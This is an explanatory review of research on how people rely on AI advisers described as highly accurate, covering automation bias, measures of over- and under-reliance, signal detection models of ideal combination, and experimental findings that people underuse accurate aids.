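# Reliance on an AI adviser described as highly accurate, and automation bias in speeded decisions

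## Terms and measures of reliance on a machine adviser

A machine adviser is a computer system that offers an answer but leaves the final decision to a person. Examples include software that marks a suspected tumour on a scan, labels an approaching aircraft as friend or foe, or judges whether two photographs show the same face. Researchers in different fields and decades have called these systems aids, decision support systems, AI or teammates. The term "adviser" here covers them all.

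Reliance is what a person does with the adviser's answer. A person over-relies by accepting a wrong answer and under-relies by rejecting a right one. Both mistakes are easy to make when there is little time to check. A reputation for accuracy also gives the person a fairly good reason not to check. The adviser's stated accuracy is how accurate people are told it is, while its observed accuracy is how accurate it proves to be in the cases they see. An experimenter can set the two independently.

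### The standard experiment

In experiments on reliance, participants see a series of cases on a screen. The adviser's category appears with each case or a little later, and the participant then picks a category, sometimes under a time limit. The researcher then has the true category, the advice and the participant's answer for every case. The design comes from psychological research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace this history in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* and date the surge of experiments with an AI advisor to around 2020.

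The timing of advice affects what a researcher can measure. Concurrent advice arrives with the case, while second-opinion advice arrives only after the person has given a first answer, which they may then revise. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used second-opinion advice. Its 249 participants answered four-option logic questions, and on each one they gave an answer, saw the AI's choice, and answered again. The experimenters set the advice to be right on four questions in each batch of six. They also disabled the submit button for 30 seconds on each question to make people read.

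That is the opposite of time pressure, and many of the field's measures come from unhurried experiments of this kind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, of which 20 asked for a first answer before showing the advice and only 4 used concurrent advice (some did both). Twenty of the 22 recruited laypeople or crowd workers. Someone with two seconds to classify a radar contact is unlikely to answer twice, so measures that need a first answer are often unavailable for fast decisions.

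A few experiments add an acknowledgement, which is an overt response to the advice itself, separate from the final decision. For example, participants may press a key to confirm that they have read the advice.

### Trust is not reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They classed reliance as behaviour and placed intention between the two, using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions only as far as circumstances permit. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis point out.

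Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = .425), leaving about four fifths of the variation in following unexplained. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

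An older experiment shows that people's beliefs about an aid's accuracy can differ from how much they rely on it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes students who flew a simulated aircraft with a monitoring aid. The aid's directives were correct 94% of the time, but the students put the figure at about 82% on average. Yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, even though gauges that they knew to be accurate contradicted those directives.

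Ibrahim and colleagues describe over-reliance as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust. Excessive trust cannot fully explain the over-reliance of Skitka's students, because their estimates of the machine's accuracy ran opposite to what that account predicts. An estimate of accuracy is a belief, not trust in Lee and See's sense, but trust is supposed to rest on that belief.

### Where the names for the errors came from

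The older terms come from engineering. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided problems with automation into misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use, which they attributed largely to false alarms. For example, if a fault occurs in 1 case out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the healthy cases, it will sound about 11 times per 1,000 cases, and only one of those alarms will signal a real fault. An operator could reasonably learn to ignore it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for what is left for the human to do.

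The term "automation bias" came out of cockpit research. In the 1990s Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, used it for the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking and checking for oneself. They divided the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine cue without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information.

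Both definitions require that the aid caused the error. People also miss things without machines, so an omission counts as automation bias only if the person would have caught the problem unaided. Skitka therefore had a comparison group monitor the same events without the aid. She had no such comparison for commission errors, because the unaided group received no directives to follow. This is less of a problem when people sort cases into categories, because the researcher can measure how often people working alone give the aid's wrong answer to the same case.

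Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is slack monitoring of a system that usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on both phenomena, which earlier writers had mostly treated separately, and proposed a single model of both. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Experts showed it as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

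The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a different research tradition and type of experiment. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked people to forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done on their course. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, chose it less often, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecasts. Participants made this choice once for all the paid rounds, so it measures whether people will hand over a whole job. It does not show that they would reject the model's advice case by case. Jennifer Logg and colleagues later found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's judgement than to a human's, and called this "algorithm appreciation". Some of the apparent conflict between the two literatures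 may arise because they ask people to do different things.

### One person, 100 cases

Suppose a person has to label each of 100 scans as either tumour or healthy tissue, with advice from a machine. The adviser is right on 90 scans. The person accepts 80 of its 90 right answers and 5 of its 10 wrong ones.

The person's final answers match the advice in 80 + 5 = 85 cases, so agreement is 85%. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer, so the person is correct in 80 + 5 = 85 cases and accuracy is also 85%. The two figures happen to be equal in this example. Over-reliance is 5 out of 10, or 50%, and under-reliance is 10 out of 90, or 11%. Always following the adviser would have given 90% accuracy.

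The same person both over-relies and under-relies, which is possible because the two rates describe different scans. "Do people trust machines too much or too little?" is therefore a bad question. Over-reliance looks more serious when judged by the rates, but it caused fewer errors: the person lost 5 correct answers by accepting wrong advice and 10 by rejecting right advice.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definitions on similar grounds. A person who scores better with the adviser than without it, but worse than the adviser does by itself, would seem to be following it too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definitions to such results have sometimes attributed most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which means following it too much.

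An accurate adviser also gives researchers few wrong answers with which to measure over-reliance. At 90% accuracy, 100 cases include only ten wrong answers, and each one moves the over-reliance rate by ten percentage points. Experimenters often use less accurate advisers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used advisers that were right 71% or 64% of the time, and He and colleagues used one that was right two thirds of the time. Findings about such advisers may not apply to one that people have good reason to think excellent.

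### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the advice. Researchers can compute it in any experiment, including timed ones, because it doesn't require people to answer before they see the advice. But it also counts every case in which the person would have given the same answer without the advice.

This is a large fault. Suppose a person who never sees the advice is right 80% of the time, the adviser is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) and both wrong on another 2% (0.2 × 0.1), so they will agree 74% of the time without any influence. A control group without advice provides this baseline for the average participant, but not for any particular answer.

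The switch rate gets around the problem by looking only at initial disagreements: of the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice, in how many did the person change to the adviser's answer? Imagine that the person with the 100 scans answered each one before seeing the advice and was right on 80. One way in which the final answers could then have come about is this:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Scans | What happened |
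|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 74 | Agreed from the start |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 6 | Switched to right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Kept a wrong answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 5 | Kept a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Switched to wrong advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Shared the adviser's error |

There were 22 disagreements and 7 switches, a switch rate of 32%. This is far below the 85% agreement rate and shows much better how far the advice moved this person.

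The four middle rows are the outcomes that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses to judge reliance: correct AI reliance, incorrect self-reliance, correct self-reliance and over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* also calculates over-reliance and under-reliance using only the cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. In the example, this lowers over-reliance from 50% to 17% (1 of 6) and raises under-reliance from 11% to 63% (10 of 16), even though the person's behavior is the same. Comparing over-reliance rates from two papers therefore requires checking their denominators.

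Most of the drop in over-reliance comes from the four shared errors in the last row. The traditional definition, as Raees and Papangelis lay it out, counts them as over-reliance because the person accepted wrong advice. The newer definition excludes them because the advice did not change the person's answer. Neither definition is obviously right. If automation bias means errors that would not have happened without the cue, the single switch to wrong advice is the only clear instance in the table. But the adviser's agreement may have discouraged the person from rechecking and catching some of the four shared errors, and a switch rate does not measure that effect.

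The switch rate also requires a first answer, and giving one may change how a person treats the advice. Because the rate counts good and bad switches together, He and colleagues report two further ratios alongside it. One is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right (6 of 16 in the example). The other is the share of right first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong (5 of 6).

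For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 45 has moved a quarter of the way to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. The measure captures partial influence, which a choice between two categories hides. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. Averages can also mislead, since a mean weight of 0.5 may describe people who all move halfway to the advice or a group in which half ignore it and half copy it. Like the switch rate, the measure does not show whether the advice was worth following.

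Where there are two categories, researchers have one more tool, from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written d′, expresses how well a person, a machine or the pair tells the categories apart. The response criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before giving one answer and not the other. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

d′ = z(share of tumours called tumour) − z(share of healthy scans called tumour)

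A radiologist who says "tumour" for 80% of scans with tumours and 20% of healthy scans has a d′ of about 1.7. Advice might raise d′, or it might leave d′ unchanged and only make the radiologist more likely to say "tumour", which finds more tumours but also produces more false alarms. A change in simple accuracy can reflect either effect.

All these measures suit a task with a definite answer and a single piece of advice. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they fit chatbots badly, because a conversation has no single moment when the user accepts advice and a reply can be partly right. That objection is much weaker for sorting scans or faces.

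### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Researchers often say that reliance should be calibrated, but "calibrated" has two meanings that are easily confused. Lee and See gave each its own term in their work on trust. "Calibration" is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, and "resolution" is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They also defined "specificity" as the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of the system rather than to the whole.

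When applied to reliance, calibration in the first sense means following the adviser about as often as it is right. Two people can both do this with the 90% adviser and still score very differently. Suppose each accepts 90 answers out of 100. One accepts all 90 right answers, rejects all 10 wrong ones and scores 100%. The other accepts 81 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, which is what choosing at random would produce on average, and scores 82%, worse than the 90% from always following the adviser.

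Many recent papers reserve "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell the adviser's right answers from its wrong ones. Guo and colleagues separate the loss from following the adviser too often or too seldom from the loss from following it in the wrong cases, and compare both with a statistical benchmark for ideal reliance. The two kinds of loss may need different remedies. Someone who misjudges the adviser's overall accuracy may only need to hear the correct figure, but that will do little for someone who already knows the figure and cannot spot the errors.

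A single score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people got better at following right advice or at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice, and participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The paper warns against interpreting the gain as evidence that participants became better at telling right advice from wrong. When an adviser is right more often than wrong, people can raise a combined score simply by following it more.

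## How much reliance would be right, and how far people fall short

To judge whether someone relied too much or too little on an adviser, researchers need to know what the best possible user would have done. That depends on more than the adviser's accuracy, because the person also sees the case and may notice something the machine missed. Researchers can use signal detection theory to put the adviser's evidence and the person's own on one scale and work out how best to combine them. When the adviser is much more accurate than the person, the best user follows it almost every time, but in experiments people follow it much less often.

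### Signal detection theory

The theory treats a choice between two categories as a judgement about noisy evidence. For example, a radiologist might have to tell scans with a tumour (the "signal") from healthy scans (the "noise"). Each scan gives the radiologist a weaker or stronger impression that a tumour is present. Scans with tumours give stronger impressions on average, but some healthy scans look worse than some scans with tumours. On a graph, the strengths of these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for each category.

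Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the radiologist can only guess, while at 5 the curves barely overlap. The response criterion is how strong the impression must be before the radiologist answers "tumour".

The formula for d′ uses the hit rate, which is the proportion of tumours called "tumour", and the false alarm rate, which is the proportion of healthy scans called "tumour". With a d′ of 1 and a criterion midway between the peaks, the hit rate is 69% and the false alarm rate is 31%. If tumours and healthy scans are equally common, the radiologist is right 69% of the time. Raising the criterion by half a standard deviation lowers the hit rate to 50% and the false alarm rate to 16%. The radiologist is now more cautious about answering "tumour", but d′ is still 1 because the curves have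 not moved.

The usual measure of this leaning is

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z again converts a proportion into standard deviations. A c of 0 means no leaning. A negative value means a leaning towards "signal" and a positive one a leaning towards "noise". The cautious radiologist has a c of 0.5.

The best place for the criterion depends on how likely a signal was before the person looked. Write p for that probability. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the ideal criterion is

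c* = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. When p is one half, c* is 0. Advice changes p, so it should move the criterion. The division by d′ means that people whose own evidence is weak should move it further.

### Rules for combining a person with an adviser

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's performance with that of seven rules for combining two judges' judgments, some of them from research on pairs of humans. The five most relevant here range from the best performance possible to nearly the worst that a willing user might produce.

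Optimal weighting is the ceiling. The adviser reports how strong its evidence is, and the person averages that with their own impression, giving more weight to whichever judge is more sensitive. If the two make their errors independently, the sensitivity of the pair is

d′pair = √(d′person² + d′aid²)

Weighting the person's and the adviser's judgments equally gives a combined d′ of (d′person + d′aid) ÷ √2, which can be lower than the adviser's own d′ when the person is a much weaker judge.

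Many advisers give only a yes or a no. The contingent criterion rule, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, suits that case. The person keeps two criteria, a lenient one for after a "yes" and a strict one for after a "no". The results for the pair are then

hit rate = HRaid × HRafter yes + (1 − HRaid) × HRafter no

false alarm rate = FARaid × FARafter yes + (1 − FARaid) × FARafter no

HR and FAR stand for hit rate and false alarm rate, and "after yes" and "after no" refer to the person working with each criterion. In the first line, the adviser either catches the signal, and the person uses the lenient criterion, or misses it, and the person uses the strict one. For the ideal version, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement, derives each criterion from the formula for c*, setting p to the probability of a signal given the adviser's answer.

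The remaining three rules can be followed without adjusting any criteria. Under "best decides", whichever of the two is more sensitive makes every decision, so a person with a superior adviser always copies it. Under probability matching, the person follows the adviser on a share of cases equal to its accuracy and uses their own judgement on the rest. People do something similar in guessing games. If one light comes on 70% of the time, they tend to bet on it about 70% of the time, although betting on it every time would win more often. Under the coin-flip rule, the person settles each disagreement at random.

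### A worked example with a 93% adviser

Suppose a person with a d′ of 1, who is right 69% of the time alone, gets yes-or-no answers from an adviser that is right 93% of the time. Suppose also that the adviser is equally accurate on both categories, the categories are equally common, and the person's errors are independent of the adviser's. The person and the adviser will then disagree on about a third of cases.

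| Rule | Correct answers | Times the person overrules the adviser, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement only | 69% | 335 |
| Coin flip | 81% | 168 |
| Probability matching | 91% | 23 |
| Best decides (always follow) | 93% | 0 |
| Ideal contingent criterion | 93% | 2 |
| Optimal weighting (the adviser also reports its strength of evidence) | 94% | 34 |

Copying the adviser gives accuracy within 0.05 percentage points of the ideal use of its yes-or-no answers, because its answer outweighs the person's own. When this adviser answers "tumour", the odds of a tumour become 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1. If a person who is right 69% of the time thinks the scan is healthy, that judgement alone gives odds of only about 2 to 1 against a tumour. Combined, the two answers still favour a tumour by about 6 to 1, and the adviser is right in 86% of all disagreements.

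Disagreeing with the adviser is therefore not enough reason to overrule it. The person's own impression must be strong enough to outweigh odds of 13 to 1 in the adviser's favor. With a d′ of 1, this happens in about 2 of every 1,000 cases, and the person is right in only 58% of those.

Probability matching loses nearly two correct answers in every 100, though it may look like sensible moderation. The loss occurs because the person chooses which cases to overrule without regard to the evidence in them.

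The ideal user overrules the adviser more often, 34 times in 1,000, when the adviser shows how strong its evidence is than when it gives only a yes or no. An adviser that is right 93% of the time overall may be little better than chance on a few cases, and a user who can see which cases those are can improve the decision with their own judgment.

Several other things can change the answer:

- **The person's ability.** With a d′ of 2 (84% correct alone), the ideal user overrules the same yes-or-no adviser on about 37 cases in 1,000 and reaches 95%. Anything that lowers d′ pushes the other way. If haste leaves people with weaker evidence of their own, the right amount of reliance goes up.
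- **Private knowledge.** Imagine that an identification system labels an aircraft hostile because its transponder does not reply, but the operator has just heard a friendly pilot report a broken transponder. If that knowledge alone would make the operator 95% sure that the aircraft is friendly, its odds of 19 to 1 beat the machine's 13 to 1 and the operator should overrule.
- **Shared errors.** Hard cases are often hard for both judges. If the 69% person were right on only 30% of the cases that the adviser gets wrong, the adviser would win 93% of disagreements, up from 86%. Overruling would make even less sense.
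- **Rare signals.** As with alarms for rare faults, most of the adviser's "tumour" answers (88%) are wrong if only 1 scan in 100 shows a tumour, and following all of them would be a mistake.
- **Unequal costs.** In the original example, a scan that the adviser calls healthy still has a 7% chance of showing a tumour. If a missed tumour is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the person should answer "tumour" anyway unless the scan itself looks reassuring.

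The right amount of reliance on a "93% accurate" adviser also depends on what the person knows, how common the categories are and how serious each kind of mistake is. Most laboratory experiments fix all of these, so researchers can conclude that people rely on the adviser too little.

### What people did with a 93% adviser

Bartlett and McCarley tested almost exactly this situation in three experiments. They asked 113 adults recruited from Flinders University in Australia to judge whether speckled squares, presented as samples of a fictional mineral, were mostly orange or mostly blue. The difference was slight, as each pixel had a 52% chance of taking the dominant colour. The instructions gave the aid's accuracy as 93% and left participants free to disagree with it. On trials with advice, the aid's answer appeared for one second before the square did. Participants then answered in their own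 time and immediately learned whether they were right. After 100 practice trials, they did 100 trials alone and 100 with the aid.

Participants had a d′ of roughly 2 on their own. If the colours were equally common, the average hit and false alarm rates imply that the aid raised their accuracy from about 84% to 90%. But they would have scored 93% by copying the aid, and an ideal user of similar ability would have reached about 95%, with half as many errors as they made with it.

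Pooled over the three experiments, people's sensitivity with the aid was 0.29 below what the "best decides" rule would have given and 0.69 below what the ideal contingent criterion would have given, but 0.27 above the coin-flip rule. Probability matching came closest, overestimating people's sensitivity by only 0.11.

In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence. Given how the experimenters generated these numbers, "Orange 2.14" meant that orange was over 600 times as likely as blue, whereas a rating of 0.2 meant odds of less than 2 to 1. Participants could have followed the aid when its ratings were high and relied on their own judgement when they were low. Yet they gained no more from the aid than participants in the remaining experiment, who saw only the colour it chose. The instructions said that higher numbers meant the aid was more likely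 to be right, but not what counted as high, which may partly explain why the numbers added no benefit.

In her doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) tried presenting the aid's judgements as confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, among other formats, but performance remained highly inefficient with all of them. In their third experiment, Bartlett and McCarley added a points system that rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones. This made no credible difference either, though the points did not affect participants' pay.

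Literal probability matching doesn't explain how participants made their decisions, because their criteria shifted much less after the aid's answer than that rule would produce. They overruled the aid more often than matching would, but still did about as well. They could manage this by overruling mainly when their own impression was strong, as someone using a contingent criterion would. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted a contingent-criterion model to the data, participants moved their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, by 0.54 after one answer and 0.60 after the other, against an ideal of 1.19. Researchers call this a "sluggish" criterion.

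A rival model, in which people simply defer on some fraction of disagreements however strong their own evidence is, fitted equally well. But it did so only if this fraction varied evenly across people from never to always, with no typical value. Bartlett and McCarley found this implausible and preferred the sluggish criterion model, in which people shift their criterion too little. *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) later compared the two models using numerical readings instead of coloured dots, at two levels of difficulty. The best fit was a mixture in which people sometimes shift their criterion too little and sometimes just defer. If so, advising people to "rely more" addresses only part of the problem, because people who defer at random also fail to use good evidence of their own.

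### Use gets worse as the adviser gets better

The evidence suggests that people waste more of the advice when the adviser is excellent. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved performance. But people did nearly as well as an ideal user could have with the 60% aid, and fell far short of that standard with the better ones.

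Efficient use of a poor aid may not reflect any skill at judging advisers. An aid that is barely better than chance offers little benefit, so a person who half ignores it loses little. Someone with a d′ of 2 could gain at most about half a percentage point of accuracy from a 60% aid, and the ideal criterion shift is only 0.2. With a 96% aid, the possible gain is over 12 points and the ideal shift is 1.6. People who are reluctant to move their criterion will therefore seem efficient with the poor aid and inefficient with the good one, even if they behave much the same with both.

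Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied both the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task between groups. Their 127 participants did a signal detection task with and without an aid. Aided performance fell short of optimal throughout, most of all when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The researchers concluded that people don't increase their dependence enough when the aid improves or the task gets harder.

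Both conditions call for a large shift in the ideal criterion, because a more accurate aid increases the numerator of the formula and a harder task reduces d′ in the denominator. With a 93% accurate aid, the ideal shift is 1.3 for a person with a d′ of 2 and 2.6 for a person with a d′ of 1. A person who can barely tell the cases apart should therefore rely almost completely on the aid, which people apparently find difficult.

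These results come from people who could take their time. They matter for fast decisions because time pressure may make easy cases harder, but people under a time limit may respond differently. For example, they may just copy the advice if they have no time to form an impression of their own.

### Overconfidence or neglect of the AI?

People may shift their criterion too little because they underestimate the adviser or because they overestimate their own ability, and the size of the shift cannot distinguish the two. The dot-colour participants behaved roughly like ideal users who thought the aid was right about three quarters of the time, when it was really right 93% of the time. But they also behaved like ideal users who accepted the 93% figure and believed their own eyesight was almost perfect, with a d′ of about 4.5.

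Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the two in an online fact-checking task. In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia as true or false. They saw the language model GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that statements rated 80% likely to be true were true about 80% of the time. Participants could search the web, earned money for accuracy and saw the correct answer after each statement. The task was not speeded, and participants took 47 seconds per statement on average.

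Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. They were more accurate than the AI when it was uncertain and less accurate when it was confident, and these differences nearly cancelled out. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, where copying it is no better than guessing, participants were right 62% of the time. When the probability was below about a third or above about 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI's answer.

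To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues used a second stage in which people judged some statements with the AI's probability and others without it. The judgements without it showed how well people could judge from their own information alone. The researchers could then compare how far each source moved people's final answers with how far it should have moved them. They defined overconfidence as reacting too strongly to one's own information and "AI neglect" as reacting too weakly to the AI's.

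Overconfidence accounted for most of the lost accuracy. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2 from ideal reasoning, while correcting AI neglect would have added 0.1. A cruder sign of overconfidence is that 29% of the statements participants called definitely false in the first stage were true. Although the decomposition assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule, and the researchers did not preregister it, the gap between the two estimates is large.

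Professional radiologists, by contrast, gave an AI's predictions too little weight. In a chest X-ray experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information about the patient, which the AI lacked, did. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, that the AI alone did better than about three quarters of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved just by following it.

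A simple model allows a comparison of the two groups. It converts each probability into log odds, the logarithm of the odds, and adds them up:

log odds of final judgement = b × log odds from the AI + c × log odds from own information

Here c is a weight, not the response criterion. If the two sources are independent and the categories are equally common, both weights should be 1. For the fact-checkers, Agarwal and colleagues estimated weights of 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for people's own information. The corresponding weights for the radiologists were 0.26 and 0.87.

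Suppose the AI puts the chance of "yes" at 95% and a person's own evidence suggests 20%. An ideal reasoner would settle on 83%. Someone who weighed the two as the fact-checkers did would reach 53%, barely a yes, and someone who weighed them as the radiologists did would reach 39% and overrule the AI. The two groups undervalue good advice for different reasons, so being told the adviser's true accuracy is more likely to help the radiologists than the fact-checkers.

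Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This is a reasonable guess, but the two experiments behind it differed in the task and the AI as well as the participants.

The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they saw themselves, though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 5% of patients have some condition, and one faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the chance at 30%. If their information is entirely the same, the right answer is still 30%, but someone who counts it as two separate pieces of evidence arrives at 78%. This is a kind of over-reliance, and it can occur even in someone who generally gives the AI too little weight. This mistake may also explain why, as Moehring told Krass, access to the AI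 made radiologists more accurate when it was confident but less accurate when it was uncertain.

If people combine evidence this badly, it may be better to divide the cases between them and the AI. In the second stage of the fact-checking study, people who saw the AI's probability for every statement were right 72.3% of the time, against 68.9% without it. Letting the AI decide the cases on which it was confident, and leaving the rest to people, raised overall accuracy to 74.9%. Showing people the AI's probability on those remaining cases contributed only 0.2 percentage points of that, a difference that was not statistically significant. The radiology study similarly concluded that cases should usually go to a human alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a human with AI help.

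A stronger AI makes the problem worse. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if the fact-checkers' adviser were GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. It was right on 86.4% of statements by itself, but people who saw its probabilities and made the final decision would be right on an estimated 83.0%. With GPT-4o, on the same statements, human involvement had slightly improved accuracy. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability as participants did in 2024, which may be wrong if people now trust these systems more. Still, it is consistent with the dot-colour experiments, in which people wasted the most potential benefit when the aid was best.

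### How general is the shortfall?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone, human or AI (g = −0.23).

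That average combines two opposite results. The combination did much worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than the humans (g = −0.54), but beat both where the humans were better (g = 0.46). In one experiment, people scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73% and the two together scored 69%. In the same experiment, people scored 81% alone at identifying birds, the AI again scored 73% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Another possibility is that people and the AI made different mistakes on the birds. If there were only two categories and the errors were independent, optimally weighting an 81% judge and a 73% judge would give about 86% accuracy, so 90% is impressive.

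A human-AI pair can do worse than the AI alone because people reject its right answers, or worse than the human alone because people accept its wrong ones. The meta-analysis's g does not distinguish between these losses, so it should not be read as a measure of under-reliance. When the AI is the better judge, though, people could match it by always following it, so a loss in those experiments means they overruled it too often or on the wrong cases. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because taking the better of two measured scores favours whichever happened to do well in that experiment. Results also varied a great deal between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

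The same pattern appears with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the much smaller set of 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Many of these experiments involved open-ended work such as writing, which is very different from sorting radar contacts, and the human checks on the agents' work were small.

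Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 meta-analysis makes people look worse than they are. When they re-examined its 74 papers, they found that the typical experiment had no practice trials, about 30 real trials and no feedback on the right answers. People in such an experiment have little chance to learn how good they or the adviser are. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback, and results were somewhat better in those conditions (g = 0.12) than in conditions without it (g = −0.17). The evidence for a difference was tentative, and none of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant.

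The objection is fair for much of the literature, but it cannot explain the shortfall in the dot-colour experiments. Participants had 100 practice trials, half of them with the aid, and learned after every trial whether they were right, yet they still did worse than the aid would have done alone.

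## What changes when people are told the adviser is highly accurate

Participants in Bartlett and McCarley's dot-colour experiments underused the aid even though they all knew it was 93% accurate. Because they all knew, the experiments cannot show whether knowing the figure helped. Other researchers have varied the description of the adviser, using four kinds: a number for its accuracy, a claim of thorough testing, a warning that it makes mistakes, and the bare label "AI" or "human expert".

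### A number for accuracy

A number is the most useful of these, because a listener can convert it into odds and weigh it against their own evidence. Someone who is right 88% of the time alone (odds of about 7 to 1) should usually keep their own answer when they disagree with an adviser they believe is 70% accurate (2.3 to 1), but switch to the adviser's answer if they believe it is 95% accurate (19 to 1).

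Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested almost exactly these figures. Their 94 participants, mostly students in Germany, judged whether each of 192 pairs of photographs showed the same man, with no time limit. They worked alone on a quarter of the pairs. On the rest, they saw a face-recognition program's verdict and a line on the screen giving its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. The stated accuracy changed from block to block, but the program was right on about 93% of pairs throughout.

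Participants did slightly better with the program than without it, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three descriptions of the program. Average accuracy, as estimated from the statistical model, was about 88% alone, 89% with the "70%" program and 90% with the other two. Kokje and colleagues concluded that revealing an AI's accuracy brings no advantage.

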